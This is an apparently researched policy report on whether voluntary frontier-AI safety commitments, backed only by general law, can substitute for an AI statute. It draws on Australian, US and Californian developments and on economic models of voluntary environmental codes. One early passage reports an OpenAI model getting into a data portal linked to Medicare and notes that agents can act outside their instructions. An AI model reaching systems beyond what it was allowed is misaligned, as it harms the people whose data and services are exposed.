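# Whether voluntary AI guardrails work when only general law stands behind them

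## What voluntary guardrails and general law are, and what it means for them to work

A voluntary guardrail is a safety practice that a company promises to follow, or that a government asks it to follow, where failing to do so carries no legal penalty in itself. Governments have relied on such practices in environmental protection, finance and online safety, and since 2023 several have done so for artificial intelligence. In the simplest form of this policy, a government passes no AI law but asks the companies that train the most capable AI models to test them for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect their systems from intruders. If a model does harm, the government leaves the response to the courts and existing regulators.

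Those courts and regulators apply general law, which covers everyone and was not written for AI. It includes negligence, consumer, privacy, company and criminal law. Australia took roughly this course from December 2025, when its National AI Plan kept established laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, chapter *Keep Australians safe*). The question is whether voluntary guardrails and general law can together do what other governments use an AI statute to do.

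The models at issue are called frontier AI. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of promises that sixteen companies made in May 2024, define the term as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A model can therefore drop out of the class simply because rivals improve. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that an earlier set of promises, which the White House obtained from seven companies in July 2023, defined frontier models as those more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, which left out models already on sale. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models.

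The main document in this field is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Each of the Seoul signatories promised to publish one. It should set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how the company will tell whether a model is close to them, and describe the safeguards that will keep risk below them. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below those thresholds. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compares twelve published frameworks in the December 2025 version of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). All twelve describe safeguards on deployment, nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development.

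The harms in question include misuse, such as a model helping someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can also act outside their instructions. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) links public unease to a string of hacking incidents involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) describes one in which an OpenAI model got into a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health system. A model can also do damage while its developer is using it only internally, so OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for the most dangerous capabilities, regardless of release plans.

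### Who writes the promise and who can enforce it

Voluntary arrangements differ mainly in how far the state takes part. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998) sorts environmental schemes this way, and the method works equally well for AI.

A company makes a unilateral pledge without state involvement, as McDonald's did when it replaced its Styrofoam "clamshell" boxes with paper packaging. A safety framework that a developer writes on its own initiative is also a unilateral pledge. The company chooses the terms, judges whether it has met them, and can rewrite them.

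An industry code binds several companies to a common text, usually through their trade association. The best-known case is Responsible Care, which the Canadian chemical industry started in 1984 after accidents such as those at Seveso and Bhopal. Börkey and Lévêque describe how the Canadian code became stricter over time. From 1993, a team of two industry members and two outsiders assessed each plant, and the association could expel a company that fell short, though by 1998 it had never done so. The French version used the same international label but relied on companies' own reports, and its codes of practice were only recommendations. Börkey and Lévêque attribute the difference to the public anger and prospect of new legislation that Canadian firms faced and French firms at the time did not. Most of the industry codes they surveyed resembled the French one or were weaker, with no provision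 for monitoring or sanctions. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which could host such a code for frontier AI.

In a public programme, a government agency writes the terms and companies choose whether to join. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme, which began in 1991, invited firms to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. Australia's Guidance for AI Adoption, a list of six voluntary practices for businesses, is also a public programme. Sometimes a government negotiates the terms with industry. Börkey and Lévêque treat these negotiated agreements as a separate type, which the White House and Seoul commitments closely resemble. This report groups those commitments with public programmes because a government backs the text and companies still decide whether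 to sign.

Co-regulation goes further, because industry drafts or runs the code but a statute lets a regulator enforce or replace it. Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, must first request a draft code from industry associations. If the commissioner finds that the draft gives the community appropriate safeguards, she may register it, which makes it enforceable. Otherwise, she may write her own standard. Breaching a code or standard on the worst material, such as child sexual abuse, can bring a company a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. A registered code is no longer a voluntary guardrail, even though companies wrote it, but it is relevant here as the nearest alternative.

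### What general law does and what a specific statute adds

General law mostly acts after harm has occurred, once someone has identified a defendant and proved a case. If an intruder uses an AI model to steal patient records from a clinic, a patient suing in negligence must decide whether to sue the intruder, the clinic, the clinic's software supplier, or the model's developer. To succeed against the developer, she must show that it owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused her loss through that failure. Much of the evidence is in the developer's files. A privacy or consumer regulator has investigative powers that she lacks, but it must still show a breach of privacy or consumer law. A developer does not commit an offence merely by skipping a safety test it had promised to run.

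The department's *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), which Australia published before it decided to rely on existing law, lists where this process may fail. Legislators drafted many laws on the assumption that it is people who act and make decisions. Victims and regulators may lack the information to show that harm has occurred. Few rules apply to training a model, and remedies are sometimes indirect or missing. The law firm Clayton Utz wrote in *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms* that many existing laws deal more with liability for causing harm than with preventing it.

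That does not make general law useless before the event. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, a standard work in the economics of law, identified four things that decide whether this incentive or direct regulation controls a risk better:

- whether the company or the public authority knows more about the risk;
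- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do;
- whether it would face a lawsuit at all;
- what each system costs to administer.

Frontier AI developers know far more about their models than officials do, which favours liability over regulation. But a biological attack could cause losses greater than any company could pay, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Both problems favour regulation.

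A specific statute imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The document is much the same as the one the Seoul signatories promised, but a Californian developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law even if nobody gets hurt. A statute can also include other duties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists those that Australia proposed in November 2026: risk assessments, incident reports to government, evaluation of models by third parties, security controls during development and deployment, and continuing disclosure. A new regulator would enforce them with penalties. It would not need to find a victim first, and it would receive information that a court would see only after a claim, if ever.

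The contrast is less clear in practice. Some older laws, such as those on medicines and medical devices, already impose duties before a product goes on sale, and they apply to AI in those products. General law can also give a voluntary promise some legal weight. Börkey and Lévêque report that a Canadian company's Responsible Care commitments, though not binding, could count against it in a lawsuit over pollution, whereas in France they had no such influence. If courts treated AI safety frameworks as Canada treated those commitments, a developer that broke its own promise would be easier to sue. This is one reason to judge guardrails and general law together.

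### Four tests of success

A voluntary code can "work" in several senses, and people who disagree about such codes are often using different measures. Uptake is the share of relevant companies that join. Compliance is how fully those companies keep their promises. Additional effect is the improvement the code causes beyond what its signatories would have done anyway. Durability is whether they still keep their promises once doing so becomes expensive. General law could affect all four, because fear of a lawsuit might lead companies to join, keep their promises or stay in the code.

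Uptake is the easiest result to measure but the least informative. Twenty companies had joined the Seoul commitments by December 2025. The original sixteen had each promised a framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. METR's comparison found twelve frameworks.

Compliance is harder to establish, because outsiders need to see inside the company. The department's *Second key update*, which summarises an international review of AI safeguards, describes the implementation of safety frameworks as mixed and hard to verify from outside. Part of the problem is that developers set the terms. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, an April 2026 comparison of AI governance regimes, says that they design the commitments, define the risks and select the criteria, and that their own reports are the only means of holding them to account. A developer can therefore comply fully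 with a threshold that it set too high to matter.

Even if every signatory complies fully and honestly, a code may not have changed anything. Suppose, for example, that there are ten developers and a code that commits its signatories to test every new model for its usefulness in cyberattacks before release. Eight of the developers sign at the end of year 2.

| Year | Models tested by the eight signatories | Models tested by the two outsiders |
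|---|---|---|
| 1 (no code) | 34 of 40 (85%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 2 (no code) | 36 of 40 (90%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 3 (code in force) | 38 of 40 (95%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |

Uptake is 80 per cent and compliance 95 per cent, and a minister could truthfully report both figures as a success. In year 3, the testing rate is 75 percentage points higher among signatories than among non-signatories, but 70 points of that gap existed before anyone signed. This is self-selection, as companies joined because they were already careful. Comparing the signatories with their own record in year 2 reduces the apparent gain to 5 points. Their testing had also risen by 5 points the year before, without a code, so if that trend would have continued anyway, the code's additional effect is zero. Ten models went untested in year 3, and eight of them came from the two companies that had not signed.

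Something close to this happened in German industry. In 1995 its main federation promised to cut fuel consumption by up to 20 per cent from 1987 levels by 2005, and by 2000 companies had already met most of the targets. Only the cement industry had records long enough to properly compare progress before and after the promise. According to a summary in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, the cement industry's fuel efficiency improved at about the same annual rate under the promise as over the previous two decades.

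Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2007) explain in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* that researchers would ideally assign companies to a programme at random and compare them with the rest. Since that almost never happens, researchers have to forecast what members would have done without the programme, or match each member to a similar company outside it. Matching is hard for frontier AI because there are few developers. Researchers must also choose a baseline, and no statistical method can settle that choice. If a voluntary code persuades a government to delay a statute, the fair comparison may be with the statute, and a code that slightly improved conduct could still have left the public worse off.

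Testing a promise's durability takes time and a situation in which keeping the promise would put the developer at a disadvantage, such as when a rival releases a stronger model and the developer's own framework requires it to wait. The Seoul text allows signatories to change their approach as the science develops, provided that they explain the change publicly. Some of that freedom is sensible in a young field, but it also allows a developer to weaken its framework and then comply fully with the weaker version. Anyone checking for backsliding therefore has to compare each version with the one before.

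### What the evidence has to decide

The disagreement over voluntary guardrails starts with developers' motives. Defenders think reputation, customers and the risk of being sued already give developers good reason to take care, so a code mainly helps them do it well. Morgenstern and colleagues set out the opposite expectation from economics, that a firm has little incentive to pay for a precaution while others benefit unless a government requires it. The record of older codes can show which view is closer to the truth, and whether firms keep promises made in easy times when they face competition.

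A second dispute is about regulatory threat, the perceived chance that a binding rule will follow if voluntary action falls short. The Canadian chemical industry acted under such a threat. It is less clear whether a code can work without one, or whether signing a code weakens the threat. In 2023, Ee and O'Brien left open whether the White House commitments would be a step towards regulation or an obstacle to it.

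Supporters of general law also have to show that claimants and existing regulators can trace harm to a developer, prove fault and recover enough to matter, including when the harm began with a model the developer never released.

If the voluntary approach falls short, a statute would not necessarily do better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. How much weight to give each danger depends partly on whether binding AI laws have changed what developers do.

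## The view that existing law and voluntary standards are enough

People who would manage frontier AI without a dedicated statute point out that existing law already covers much of what AI does. An employer who discriminates against job applicants breaks the law whether a manager or software rejects them. One of the fullest cases for starting from such laws is *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), by Australia's Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser. The report argues that AI seldom creates a wholly new kind of harm and more often makes an existing kind easier to cause, as with faked images or the manipulation of public opinion, so regulators should concentrate on the added risk.

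### The case for existing law

A technology-neutral law targets a harm without naming the tool that causes it. The Productivity Commission prefers such laws because they stay relevant when tools change. A rule that covers only AI leaves a loophole for anyone who does the same harm by other means. It may also discourage businesses from using a new tool that is no more dangerous than the old one.

Existing laws also already have agencies and courts to enforce them. The National AI Plan, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, cites a Treasury review that found Australians have the same strong consumer protections for AI products as for traditional ones. A new statute might overlap with older rules, and its meaning would be uncertain until courts had ruled on it.

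The regulators who enforce existing law know the industries they supervise. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices in Australia, reviewed its own legislation in 2025 and found it largely appropriate for AI, though it thought terms such as "manufacturer" and "sponsor" might need amending. The Commission recommends that other agencies use this review as a template.

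This argument works better for AI in a hospital or a bank than for the development of a frontier model. The completed reviews the Commission lists cover health care, medical devices and consumer law. Model development has no regulator of its own. Australia's AI Safety Institute tests frontier models but has no regulatory powers.

When a review finds a gap in the law, the Commission would fill only that gap. It distinguishes four kinds of gap.

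| Gap | Preferred response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI creates a harm, or makes a rare one common | A new technology-neutral rule | Sexual deepfakes |
| A law covers the harm but may not apply to AI | Clearer wording | Who counts as a "manufacturer" |
| A law applies, but AI makes breaches much more likely | More enforcement or higher penalties | Fraud |
| A law applies, but AI makes it hard to say who is liable | Depends on the case | Developer, business or user |

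Deepfakes are the best example of this method. AI made it easy to produce fake sexual images of real people, and in 2024 the Australian parliament amended the criminal code to prohibit sharing sexual images without consent, whether real or fake. The offence does not depend on how the software works. The Law Council, Australia's national lawyers' body, responded to the Commission's interim report in *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). It expected that copyright law could deal with AI in much the same way, having adapted to earlier technologies.

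The Commission accepts that neutral laws sometimes fall short. Australia requires imported vehicle models to meet design rules before they can go on its roads, because the government judged that general rules would not control the risk of defects well enough. Someone who thinks a frontier model is more like a car than like a new way of committing fraud could accept most of the Commission's reasoning and still want a statute.

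### The case for voluntary standards

General law has few rules on how to test a model or when to delay its release. Supporters of this view leave those decisions to voluntary standards, mainly because developers know more about their models than legislators do.

Wildeford adds in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that governments need to see a practice work voluntarily before they write it into law, because otherwise they have no evidence that the rule will be workable and will not backfire. In the meantime, a government can state the result it wants and let companies find practical ways to reach it. Wildeford describes this as a common route to industry safety standards, citing early aviation. But if companies publish too little for outsiders to judge whether a practice reduced risk, legislators will learn little from the trial period.

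Voluntary standards are quick to change. If a safety test stops working, the body that wrote the code can replace it within weeks, whereas amending a statute takes parliamentary time. Australia published ten voluntary guardrails in 2024 and condensed them into six practices the following year, but an AI bill that Canada's government introduced in June 2022 lapsed before the 2025 election. However, a statute can leave some details open. California's AI statute requires a large developer to follow a safety framework that the developer writes itself.

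A statute that prescribes the safety process itself is more likely to lock in immature practice. The Productivity Commission thought the ten guardrails suitable as voluntary guidance and noted that larger organisations already followed similar approaches, but it objected to making them compulsory for three reasons. First, the government proposed to apply them to all high-risk uses of AI without first working out which ones existing law could handle. Second, the proposal treated every general-purpose model above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk, which could have included tools such as ChatGPT. Third, the guardrails prescribed processes, such as testing and risk management, which do not directly prevent harm and which makers of medical devices already had to follow.

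The complaint about ChatGPT is weaker when the concern is frontier AI, because the model behind a popular chatbot may also be among the most capable in the world. The complaint about duplication is stronger, at least in sectors that already have detailed safety rules.

The Commission cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law, to show how costly a broad technology law can be. One survey found that firms with at least 5,000 employees spent more than US$3 million on average adapting to it, and smaller firms bore a proportionally higher burden. Other studies found that venture investment in European technology fell by 24 per cent relative to the United States and that the number of new apps entering the global market halved. The Commission acknowledges that most of this evidence is short-term and that changes in market concentration may explain some of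 the effects. The GDPR also covers organisations of every size across the economy, while a frontier AI statute might cover only a handful of large companies. The evidence is therefore a stronger argument against economy-wide guardrails than against a law for frontier developers.

Some also worry that investment will go elsewhere. The AIIA, an Australian technology industry association, told the Productivity Commission that uncertainty about new rules had created a "wait-and-see" effect. When the Commission released its interim report, Commissioner Stephen King warned that economy-wide AI rules could leave Australia behind and limit "a potentially enormous growth opportunity".

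The Commission values that opportunity at about A$116 billion of extra GDP over a decade. It reached this "back of the envelope" figure by assuming that AI would raise multifactor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by 2.3 per cent. With the lowest estimate in the studies it reviewed, 0.5 per cent, the gain would be A$26 billion. Both figures measure what AI might add to the economy, not what guardrails would cost. Mandatory guardrails would cost A$11.6 billion over the decade if they deterred a tenth of the larger gain, and about A$1.2 billion if they deterred a hundredth. In its chapter on AI, the Commission does not estimate what share of the gain guardrails would deter.

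Australia also has little frontier development to lose. The Commission cites an estimate that the United States has just under three-quarters of the world's computing power for AI. An Australian statute would probably pose more risk to data-centre projects and access to foreign models than to any local frontier developer.

Waiting to legislate also creates uncertainty for investors. MYOB, a business software company, asked the Commission for clarity about whether and when the guardrails would become law. A government that promises to legislate if it finds a gap leaves that question open. The Commission responds that an explicit commitment to use AI-specific law only as a last resort would give businesses more certainty.

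### The strong and weak versions

These arguments can lead to two different conclusions. In the strong version, governments need no AI statute, because general law and voluntary standards will be enough and ordinary amendments can close any gap. In the weak version, governments should wait to legislate for AI until someone has shown a gap that ordinary law cannot fill. Both versions lead to the same policy at first, so their supporters are easy to confuse.

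The Productivity Commission holds the weak version of this view. In its interim report of August 2025, it advised the government to pause work on mandatory guardrails until it had finished reviewing existing law. By the final report in December, the National AI Plan had dropped the guardrails, and the Commission welcomed the change. It still accepted that some risks might eventually require AI-specific legislation.

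Business groups generally supported the delay. The Law Council supported the reviews but had reservations about pausing the guardrails in the meantime. The Human Technology Institute, another participant in the inquiry, proposed working on the reviews and the guardrails at the same time. The Commission replied that nobody could design sensible guardrails before knowing what existing law did.

Australian ministers also held the weak version up to July 2026. The National AI Plan left room for more regulation if existing law proved insufficient. Speaking as the assistant minister responsible for technology, Charlton said in *AI Safety Forum* that the government would work through existing regulators and give them new powers where necessary. He described this as "faster rules, applied by regulators who already understand their sectors". But he also said that governments must respond to frontier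 risks before they can fully prove them, because by the time the evidence is undeniable, it may be too late to get ahead of the risk. That position is hard to reconcile with waiting for proof that existing law is insufficient.

Not all critics of the government wanted a single AI Act. Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026) reports that the independent MP called the government's approach hands-off but did not necessarily favour one comprehensive statute. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, thought it mattered less whether new protections were in one law or several. A government could impose every duty of a frontier AI statute by amending older laws. Anyone who holds the strong version of this view therefore has to reject the duties themselves, whichever law contains them.

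In the United States, the Trump administration has come closer to the strong version. In September 2026 it obtained a voluntary accord from six companies on internal controls and independent audits. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country would stick to self-regulation. CBS News reported in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* that the companies signed as calls mounted for tighter guardrails, so they were under some political pressure.

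*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a "de facto AI model licensing system" separate from voluntary promises. The government had not published the framework for this system by mid-October, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered. If this description is right, the US government was combining self-regulation with a form of control that the public could not inspect.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a qualified defence of the accord. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulatory standard, but noted that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. An obvious one is what should happen to state laws such as California's, which a voluntary accord cannot override. Four days earlier, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono,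 2026) had argued that a federal AI framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaced the patchwork of state rules. After the November elections, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) described an opportunity for light-touch legislation, because many members of Congress wanted heavier regulation but any bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

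This position does not oppose every AI statute. Another Cato writer, Frazier (2026), argues in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* for limiting new governance to clear market failures and to cases where legal uncertainty holds back important development. Even so, a light federal law that displaced California's could leave developers with fewer binding duties than they have now.

The earlier American commitments also fit the weak version. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies intended their promises to last only until regulations covering much the same issues came into force.

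Supporters of the weak version need a way to tell when to stop waiting. Lawyers can check, before anyone is hurt, whether any existing law would require a developer to report a dangerous incident. Australia's 2024 proposals paper had already listed several places where existing law might fail. The Commission wanted agencies to show, for each use of AI, how much risk it added and why existing rules could not be adapted. As a government demands more proof, the weak version becomes more like the strong one in practice.

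### What the view predicts

If developers already have good reason to take care, signatories should do more than similar companies outside the code, and more than their own earlier record would suggest. The Commission found good habits among larger organisations, but those organisations might have had them without the code, so the finding is not evidence of such a difference.

The view also implies that companies will keep their promises even as doing so becomes harder. They could still replace a safety test that no longer works, but repeatedly relaxing a limit just before a model reaches it would contradict this prediction.

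When a serious failure occurs, general law should make the responsible company pay enough to change its behaviour. General law might also give the promises themselves some legal force. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, tells companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that follows this advice may keep its promises more carefully, or it may make fewer of them.

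The weak version also predicts that governments will find and close gaps in the law before the gaps lead to serious harm. The strong version is true only if binding AI laws have made little difference to how developers behave in the places that have such laws.

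## The views that voluntary codes need a legal threat or binding duties

People who doubt that voluntary codes and general law are enough fall into two groups. Some hold the legal-threat view, that a code can work well as long as companies believe a binding rule will follow if they fall short. Others hold the binding-duties view, that frontier developers should have statutory duties however believable the threat is, because harm may be irreversible, companies are racing each other, and outsiders cannot see what happens inside them. The two groups disagree about what a government should do once companies start to cooperate.

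### What a company will pay to avoid a law

If a mandate would cost a developer $100 million, and the developer thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of passing, the expected cost is $60 million. If voluntary action would cut that chance to 10 per cent, the expected cost would fall to $10 million, so the developer would spend up to $50 million on that action. If the mandate had only a 10 per cent chance to begin with, the developer would spend at most $10 million to remove the threat altogether.

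If the developer expects legislators to pass the mandate with 60 per cent probability whatever it does, the threat gives it no reason to act early, because its spending would not make the mandate less likely. The example also assumes that voluntary spending is wasted if the law passes anyway. If the same safety tests would count towards complying with the law, the developer could justify spending slightly more, about $56 million in the first case.

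Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, adds liability to this calculation. In her model, a firm can adopt a safety measure now or wait to see whether the government imposes it. It adopts the measure voluntarily if

B<sub>v</sub> + S − C<sub>v</sub> − qL ≥ r(B<sub>m</sub> − C<sub>m</sub> − qL) + (1 − r)(B<sub>0</sub> − pL).

The left side is what the firm expects from acting voluntarily. This is its revenue and goodwill (B<sub>v</sub>) plus any subsidy (S), minus the cost of the measure (C<sub>v</sub>) and the expected loss from an accident, where L is what an accident would cost the firm and q is the chance of one with the measure in place. The right side is what the firm expects from waiting. With probability r, the government imposes the measure, and the firm earns revenue B<sub>m</sub> and bears cost C<sub>m</sub>. Otherwise the firm does nothing, earns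 revenue B<sub>0</sub> and faces a higher accident risk, p.

For example, a safety measure might cost a developer $70 million if it acts voluntarily and $100 million under a less flexible mandate. The measure would cut the chance of a serious accident from 3 to 1 per cent, without bringing a subsidy or affecting revenue. How likely a mandate must be before the developer acts voluntarily then depends on how much it expects to lose in an accident.

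| Expected loss if an accident happens | Lowest chance of a mandate at which the developer acts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| $1 billion | 62.5% |
| $3 billion | 25% |
| $3.5 billion | 0% |

General law and the threat of regulation can therefore partly replace each other. The less a developer expects courts to make it pay for the harm it causes, the stronger the threat of a statute must be to make it follow a voluntary code. How often courts would make developers pay is a separate question.

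In Segerson's model, a firm always acts voluntarily if it would otherwise certainly face a mandate, because acting voluntarily costs no more and may earn it goodwill. But Segerson assumes that the voluntary measure protects people as well as the mandate would. In practice, a company may hope to prevent a law by doing less than the law would require.

### When forestalling a law helps the public

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett gave the best-known defence of such bargains in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut. Citizens then decide whether to pay the cost of organising for a law. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. Companies can cut enough pollution at the start that citizens would gain too little from a law to justify the cost of organising.

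Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to citizens, and a campaign for it would cost them $30 million and have a 60 per cent chance of success. Their expected gain from campaigning is $30 million. If companies voluntarily provide protection worth just over $50 million, a law would add slightly less than $50 million. A 60 per cent chance of that is worth less than the campaign would cost, so citizens don't campaign. They are better off, with just over $50 million instead of an expected $30 million. Lyon explains in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003) that if the companies do too little, citizens can still use the political resources they have saved to press for a law.

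That defence depends on citizens knowing what they have received. If the companies' measures appear to be worth $50 million but are worth only $5 million, citizens give up the campaign and end up worse off. Neighbours already find it hard to measure a chemical plant's emissions, and a developer's internal safety testing is even harder to assess because the public may see only what the developer publishes.

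Governments can also negotiate with companies directly, as in the model of a regulator and a polluter in Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997). They find that with a single firm, there is always a deal that benefits both sides, but how much pollution the firm cuts depends on how likely legislation is. A strong enough threat of legislation makes the best outcome for society possible, though not certain.

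A simple example based on these models shows why. Suppose each unit of protection is worth $20 million to the public, and the company's costs rise steeply, so that five units cost $25 million and ten cost $100 million. Ten units would be best for society. If a law requiring ten units has an even chance of passing, the company's expected cost is $50 million, so it would voluntarily agree to as many as seven units, which cost $49 million. Waiting for the law has an expected net benefit to society of $50 million, so a government could do slightly better by accepting as few as three units, which are worth $60 million and cost $9 million. The agreement could fall anywhere from three to seven units, depending on who bargains better. With a 90 per cent chance of legislation, the range would be seven to nine.

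Such a deal can benefit both sides even if it delivers less protection than a law, because it is certain and saves the cost of legislating. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* reaches a similarly favourable result when environmental and industry groups both lobby the legislature. The Danish economist Hansen, however, finds that some agreements could raise companies' costs and still leave society worse off. He finds that giving the legislature an effective veto makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

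A firm's early voluntary action can also weaken the legal threat behind a later agreement. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a firm that cleans up a little before the regulator acts. The regulator then has less to gain from a law and puts less effort into getting one passed. If the regulator can only legislate, society still benefits from the firm's early action. But if it goes on to negotiate an agreement, its threat is weaker, and society ends up worse off than if the firm had done nothing early. This result depends on the regulator being able to influence a law's chance of passing. If it can influence only how strict the law is, the firm's early action makes no difference to welfare.

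Frontier AI has followed a similar order in some places, where developers published safety frameworks before governments negotiated commitments based on them. The model explains how a sincere improvement in conduct could delay a statute, though it does not prove that these frameworks did.

Lyon describes another way society can lose. If companies expect a helpful voluntary programme whenever they defeat a bill, they have more reason to fight the bill and less reason to act beforehand. American industries tended to regulate themselves when they faced a strong threat of law, while government-sponsored voluntary programmes tended to appear after the threat had gone. In early 1993, the Clinton administration proposed taxes on energy, but it dropped the idea by June after fierce industry resistance. Its climate plan later that year relied on voluntary programmes and subsidies, including $200 million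 a year for energy-efficient technology. On the legal-threat view, a government that announces a code because it cannot pass a law should expect little from the code.

### Why a threat needs more than one step

A government's threat can be too drastic to be believable. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite made this point at a seminar in 1989. He explains in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that some agencies' only real power is to take away a company's licence. Forcing a television station off the air is politically impossible in all but extraordinary cases, so the station has little reason to fear losing its licence.

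Braithwaite proposes an enforcement pyramid, in which the regulator starts with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it. It stops as soon as the company complies. Most cases should end at persuasion because companies know that harsher steps can follow, so removing the harshest steps would make persuasion less effective.

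Braithwaite drew a separate pyramid for whole industries. Self-regulation is at the base, followed by enforced self-regulation, in which the state plays a central part in setting norms, monitoring and enforcement. Above that are detailed government rules, first with discretionary penalties and then with automatic ones. Ian Ayres and Braithwaite developed both pyramids in *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

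Braithwaite argues that most companies obey the law most of the time because it is the law, but that executives also have profit-seeking moments. Persuasion alone invites executives to cheat in those moments, and constant punishment alienates the ones who were trying to behave well. A regulator can deal with both motives by cooperating until a company cheats, then getting tough, and forgiving the company if it reforms.

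His evidence was suggestive at best. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and colleagues found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The central bank could take over other banks, for example, and oil and gas regulators could halt production on a rig. He called these agencies "Benign Big Guns" and thought their reserve powers might explain why they could take a soft approach. But the study could not measure whether they achieved more than other agencies, and an agency that never uses its powers may simply be too close to its industry.

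A government with no AI statute has almost none of the steps in this pyramid. It can ask a developer to keep its promise, or threaten to pass a law, which may take years and would apply to every developer. It cannot fine a single company for skipping a test. Australia's co-regulatory scheme for online safety has more of the middle steps, but it needed a statute. A government that wants to use the pyramid would therefore need to legislate for at least some reserve powers in advance.

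### Free riders and poor performers

A threat against a whole industry gives each firm a reason to let others meet the target. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical firms. Each earns $100 while emitting ten units of pollution. The government wants to reduce total emissions from 20 units to 16 and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the firms miss that target. If both firms join a voluntary agreement, each cuts two units at a cost of $4, but if only one joins, it has to cut all four, at a cost of $16.

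| | Firm B joins | Firm B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A joins | A earns $96, B earns $96 | A earns $84, B earns $100 |
| Firm A stays out | A earns $100, B earns $84 | Each earns $64 after tax |

If A expects B to join, it does better by staying out. Otherwise it does better by joining, because it keeps $84 instead of the $64 it would keep under the tax. One firm therefore joins and the other free rides. The industry meets the target, but the clean-up costs $16 instead of the $8 it would cost if the firms shared the work. With a tougher target of 12 units, both firms might instead stay out.

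This is reassuring for pollution, since the river is equally clean whichever firm reduces its discharge. It is much less reassuring for frontier AI, because if one developer leaves its most dangerous model poorly secured, extra care by a rival does not stop an intruder from stealing that model. Most of the danger may therefore remain even if a code covers most developers.

Companies may also sign a code without meaning to follow it. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) explains why. After a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, released gas that killed thousands of people in 1984, share prices fell across the chemical industry. The public could not tell careful companies from careless ones, so all of them shared a reputation. That gave large companies a reason to support Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary code, but poor performers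 also had reasons to join. They could use membership to reassure critics, or as evidence of diligence if someone sued.

Economists call it adverse selection when a code attracts the companies that most need its good name. Lenox reports that some large, cleaner companies joined the American version of Responsible Care, but that dirtier companies were generally more likely to join. Members could then relax their efforts because the code's reputation protected them, which is known as moral hazard. In both cases, careless members damage the reputation that careful members work to maintain.

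Self-selection can therefore bias a simple comparison of members and non-members in either direction. In the earlier example of a testing code, careful developers signed, which made the code look more effective than it was. If careless developers sign to improve their image, a useful code could look harmful.

Lenox's main remedy is to check members' conduct and expel those that fail. In a comparison of four industry programmes, those that had expelled members avoided attracting poor performers. But other differences between the industries could explain this, and four programmes are too few to rule them out. Expulsion also does nothing about companies that never joined, and competition law limits how far members can punish outsiders.

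Trade associations dislike expelling the companies that pay their fees. Nash describes in *Industry Codes of Practice* how slowly the American chemical association put pressure on its members. The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership in 1989, but set no deadline, and at first only an outside consultant knew how each company was doing. In 1996 it set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving the names of lagging companies to a committee of its board. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association maintained that it had never expelled any.

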